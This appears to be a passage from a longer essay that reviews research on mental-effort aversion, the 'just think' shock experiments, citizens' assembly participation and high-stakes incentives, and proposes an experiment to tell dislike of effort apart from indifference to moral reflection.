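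Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, raise two further objections. They argue that asking people how hard they had to work measures the difficulty of the task rather than how intensely they were thinking. Someone using a badly designed ticket machine might give a high score without thinking intensely. They also doubt that the studies included thinking that people had started on their own initiative. Theories of intrinsic motivation, which deal with activities that people do for their own sake, predict that such thinking feels less unpleasant the more effort people put into it.

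The second objection matters a great deal because Gloor's reflectors choose their own questions. The scholar who would happily spend three centuries on population ethics would be doing what he likes, so ratings of assigned tasks may be very weak evidence about him. They are probably better evidence about the nurse, who would be working through moral theory out of duty.

Even if mental effort always feels bad, people can still be willing to make it. David and colleagues argue that the millions of people who play chess enjoy the game despite the effort, not because of it. The nurse's concern for her patients could outweigh the unpleasantness in the same way, but Ruth has no motive that would.

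How much of this aversion to mental effort a designer could remove depends on its cause, which researchers have not settled. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) review the rival explanations in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, using a standard memory task. Participants watch a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter a fixed number of steps earlier. As that number rises, people report more effort, and some will give up money or accept physical pain to avoid the hardest versions.

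One explanation is that concentrating on a task means missing out on whatever else the mind could be doing. If so, pausing the outside world helps less than one might expect. Even with no patients waiting, the nurse could still be daydreaming or out on the water, and study would feel harder in a house with more attractions. Otto and colleagues think this explanation may be too loose. Daydreaming is worth the same whether the letter to remember was two steps back or three, so the theory needs further assumptions to explain why three feels harder. Other theories attribute the difficulty to the amount of information a person has to process, or to the brain's energy use. If energy use is the cause, a designer working with an emulated brain might be able to remove the difficulty, though this would raise the same doubts as leaving out hunger.

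### Alone with one's thoughts

Much of the work in the house would be sitting and thinking, and some well-known experiments seem to show that people will go to great lengths to avoid it. In *Just think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) ran 11 studies in which participants spent 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but entertain themselves with their thoughts. In the first six, 146 students did this in a bare room without their phones. On average, they rated their enjoyment at 5.12 on a nine-point scale, and more than half found it hard to concentrate.

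In another study, Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned 15 students to think and 15 to do something on their own, such as reading or listening to music. The thinkers rated their enjoyment at 3.20 and the others at 6.87. The researchers found similar results among people aged 18 to 77 recruited at a farmers' market and a church.

In the most famous of the studies, participants could press a button to give themselves an electric shock. All of them had already felt the shock, and the main analysis included only the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid another. During 15 minutes alone, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people would rather do something unpleasant than just think.

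Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, re-examined the original data and disagreed. The middle of the enjoyment scale was labelled "somewhat enjoyable", so an average rating near the middle meant participants had mildly enjoyed themselves. Most of the 42 never pressed the button. Of the 18 who did, 14 said they were curious about the shock or interested in its effects. Fox and colleagues also pointed out that people can like watching television more than thinking without disliking thinking, and that even eating chocolate would become unpleasant after 12 minutes without a break.

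In their reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) put less weight on the ratings and more on what people did. Between 32 and 54 per cent of participants, depending on the study, admitted breaking the rules by, for example, using their phones. Curiosity seemed a weak explanation for the shocks, since the participants already knew what one felt like. Fox and colleagues had cited nine studies in which people found mind-wandering mildly pleasant, but Wilson and colleagues answered that those studies concerned thoughts that arrive unprompted. Their own participants had to direct their thoughts, which may be much harder to enjoy.

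*Cross-cultural consistency and relativity in the enjoyment of thinking versus doing* (2018) reports a replication with 2,557 people in 11 countries. In every country, participants assigned to do something enjoyed themselves more than those assigned to think for pleasure. In *Cultural Differences in Intentionally-Enjoyed Thought*, Buttrick adds that thinking for pleasure seems no more fun than proofreading.

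The shocks, however, are probably weak evidence of how much people dislike thinking. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, ran four experiments with 254 people. In the first, participants could choose between buttons that gave a mild shock, a familiar one, a stronger one or one of random strength. Of the 70 participants, 62 shocked themselves, and most of them tried every type, although someone who just wanted a distraction could have used only the mild button. With nine extreme cases excluded, participants used the mild button somewhat more than the strong one, so they were not indifferent to pain. In the later experiments, some participants had help thinking of pleasant things and still shocked themselves. Eder and colleagues concluded that curiosity was a more likely motive than escape from thinking.

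Their participants rated the 15 minutes as slightly pleasant overall, and the more bored they were, the more shocks they tended to give themselves. Bored people may therefore try whatever is within reach, which fits the three simulated stays in which Ruth began talking to the adviser when rain kept her indoors. It also suggests that she spent a month rowing because a boat was available, so a designer could probably get her to ask more questions by taking it away. But if she asked only out of boredom, she would have been just as likely to press a button, and a reflector who felt trapped might become as resentful as the prisoner in the box.

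A less drastic change would be to give people specific topics to think about. *Psychological and physiological effects of applying self-control to the mobile phone* describes four studies by Alahmadi and colleagues, who told some participants to think about whatever they wanted and had others write down enjoyable topics first. Those who wrote down topics enjoyed the time more, and their minds wandered less. Wilson and colleagues had tried something similar and found almost no effect. Participants who spent a few minutes planning their thoughts rated their enjoyment at 4.97, compared with 4.94 for the rest. So preparation sometimes helps, but a designer could not rely on it.

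The participants were asked to have a good time, and none of them had to think about what they valued. Someone who finds it hard to amuse themselves for fifteen minutes might still think hard about a question that worries them. The house also offers books, experiments and conversation. These studies give us reason to expect that many reflectors will need such things, but they do not show how many would care about the question.

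### Accepting an invitation

Some political scientists have tested willingness more directly by inviting people to discuss public questions. In *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?*, Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010) used two large national samples in the United States to test many scholars' assumption that most citizens dislike politics and would rather leave it to others. They asked people a hypothetical question about their willingness to deliberate, and also made a real offer of a session with their own member of Congress.

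Willingness to deliberate was much more widespread than the sceptics had expected, and it was highest among people less likely to take part in ordinary party politics, including younger people, racial minorities and people with low incomes. Neblo and colleagues concluded that these people saw deliberation as a partial alternative to politics as usual.

A designer who judged these people's interest by their political activity would have underestimated it, because they disliked politics in its usual form. Some people bored by moral philosophy may likewise care about its questions when they come up in another form. A man who cannot finish a chapter on population ethics might talk for hours with his sister about whether to have a third child. The adviser should try presenting the question as a personal decision like that one before concluding that he is uninterested.

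But telling a member of Congress what one thinks about a current issue is much more familiar than examining one's own values for years. It also offers an unusual reward, the attention of somebody powerful. People who accepted might have cared more about being heard than about finding out whether they were wrong.

Invitations that demand more time get a much poorer response. Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly chosen members of the public, often for several weekends, to hear evidence and make recommendations. In 2019 the organisers of Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households, and fewer than 1,800 people volunteered, or about 6 per cent. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan and colleagues, 2020) reports that usually only 2 to 5 per cent of the people contacted are willing to take part.

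We can't conclude that 95 per cent of people are like Ruth, because some never open the letter and others work at weekends or have nobody to look after their children. For *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, Jacquet (2017) interviewed people in Belgium who had turned down such invitations. Their reasons included full diaries, a dislike of public meetings, doubts about their own competence, alienation from politics and a belief that the meeting would change nothing. Some also said that their lives centred on family, work and friends.

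The house would remove several of these obstacles. Time outside has stopped, so nobody has a scheduling conflict, and a reflector who hates meetings can work alone. The adviser could help someone who felt incompetent, and the statement at the end has consequences. The people who concentrate on their private lives come closest to Ruth, but they may not share her indifference, since someone can care about public questions and still put their children first. Stated reasons probably make indifference look rarer than it is, because it is much more polite to tell an interviewer that one is busy than that one does not care.

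The low rates are still a problem for any design that waits for volunteers. Suppose 5 per cent of people accept and only one in ten of the others is truly uninterested. The uninterested would then make up 9.5 per cent of the population, almost twice as many as the volunteers. The design would also leave out the remaining 85.5 per cent, who might have reflected if the invitation had suited them.

### Whether higher stakes help

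A designer might hope that people would try harder if the question were important enough. Otto and colleagues cite many studies in which larger rewards led people to accept harder mental work and do it better. But most laboratory payments are small, so it was unclear what a very large one would do.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, tested this with 1,236 college students in Nairobi, using four common kinds of mistake. One appears in a well-known puzzle where a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The other three mistakes were ignoring how common something is to begin with, letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and failing to think through what would follow in different cases.

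Some students received nothing for a correct answer, some could earn an ordinary laboratory payment, and others could earn about a hundred times as much, which was more than a month's income. Students offered the largest payment tried harder, spending about 40 per cent longer on their answers. But their answers were only slightly better or no better, and the payment did not come close to removing the mistake in any of the tasks.

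These results suggest that people can be willing to reflect and still not succeed. The payment raised the weight that students gave to a good answer, which is *w* in the earlier model of effort, but the extra time did little to help students who could not see what was wrong with their first answer. Reflectors who cared intensely might also work longer without getting much further. The house has an advantage here, because the students had no adviser to point out the mistake, and a good explanation of the bat-and-ball problem takes less than a minute.

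Payment would be even harder to use for questions about values. Enke and colleagues could reward correct answers because they already knew them. A designer with no known answer to check Ruth's statement of her values against could pay her only for the time she spent or for how thorough the statement looked. She might then write forty careful pages for the money, much as Callard's student Brad would study music for the grade.

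Money motivates almost everyone because almost everyone wants it, whereas the stakes in the house motivate only people who care about those affected. Even those people may not try if they think the task is hopeless. David and colleagues describe an experiment in which Richter and colleagues used participants' cardiovascular responses to measure effort at four levels of difficulty. Effort rose over the first three levels, but participants stopped trying at the fourth, which was impossible. People who reflect without ever seeing a correct answer may likewise decide that the task is impossible and give up, even though they still care about it. An adviser could help by showing them what they had already ruled out.

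### An experiment to tell dislike of effort from indifference

Researchers could tell the nurse apart from Ruth by varying how much work an answer takes while keeping the subject and the stakes the same. They would also have to account for people who avoid information because they fear what it will oblige them to do, and for people who will try anything to relieve boredom.

Suppose researchers pay 3,000 adults to attend a morning of unspecified tasks, so that interest in ethics does not affect who comes. Each participant must divide £50,000 between charities that help people alive today and projects that would mainly benefit people born after 2100. The researchers will carry out one randomly chosen participant's decision. Before deciding, 1,000 people can choose to spend an hour reading the main arguments, another 1,000 can choose to hear a two-minute summary of them, and the last 1,000 can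 choose to hear an unrelated two-minute talk on how the building's heating works. Anyone who declines can use their phone, but nobody can leave early.

The share of people who accept the heating talk shows how many will listen to anything. Suppose 15 per cent accept the hour-long reading, 60 per cent the two-minute summary and 35 per cent the heating talk. Then at least 25 per cent (60 − 35) would accept the summary but not the heating talk, so the subject must have made a difference to them. At most 15 per cent would do the reading, so at least 10 per cent (25 − 15) were interested enough for two minutes but not for an hour, and for them the obstacle was effort. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the 10 per cent figure is about five points.

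The 40 per cent who decline the summary could be uninterested in it or afraid of it. To find out which, the researchers could ask each of them how much they would pay to hear it, or to avoid hearing it, then draw a price at random and carry out the trade if the person's answer allows it. This gives people a reason to answer honestly. The researchers would do the same for the heating talk to measure how much two minutes of listening is worth to each person.

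| Participant | Hour of reading | Two-minute summary | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares but dislikes the work | Declines | Accepts | Would pay to hear the summary |
| Does not care about the subject | Declines | Treats it like the heating talk | About the same for both talks |
| Fears what it would oblige them to do | Declines | Declines | Would pay more to avoid the summary than the heating talk |

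The researchers could also offer everyone an hour of equally difficult reading on a subject they had listed as an interest at sign-up. Someone who reads closely about railway signalling for an hour but does not want the two-minute summary is not put off by effort.

To see whether indifference lasts, the researchers would take the people who declined to hear the summary, pay a randomly chosen half to hear it, and invite everyone back a month later for the hour of reading. If those who had heard it were more likely to return than those who hadn't, some of the indifference would have come from never having encountered the question. The people who had heard the summary, shown no fear of it and still stayed away would be the most like Ruth. The researchers could offer some of them a month in a quiet house, with an adviser and a boat.
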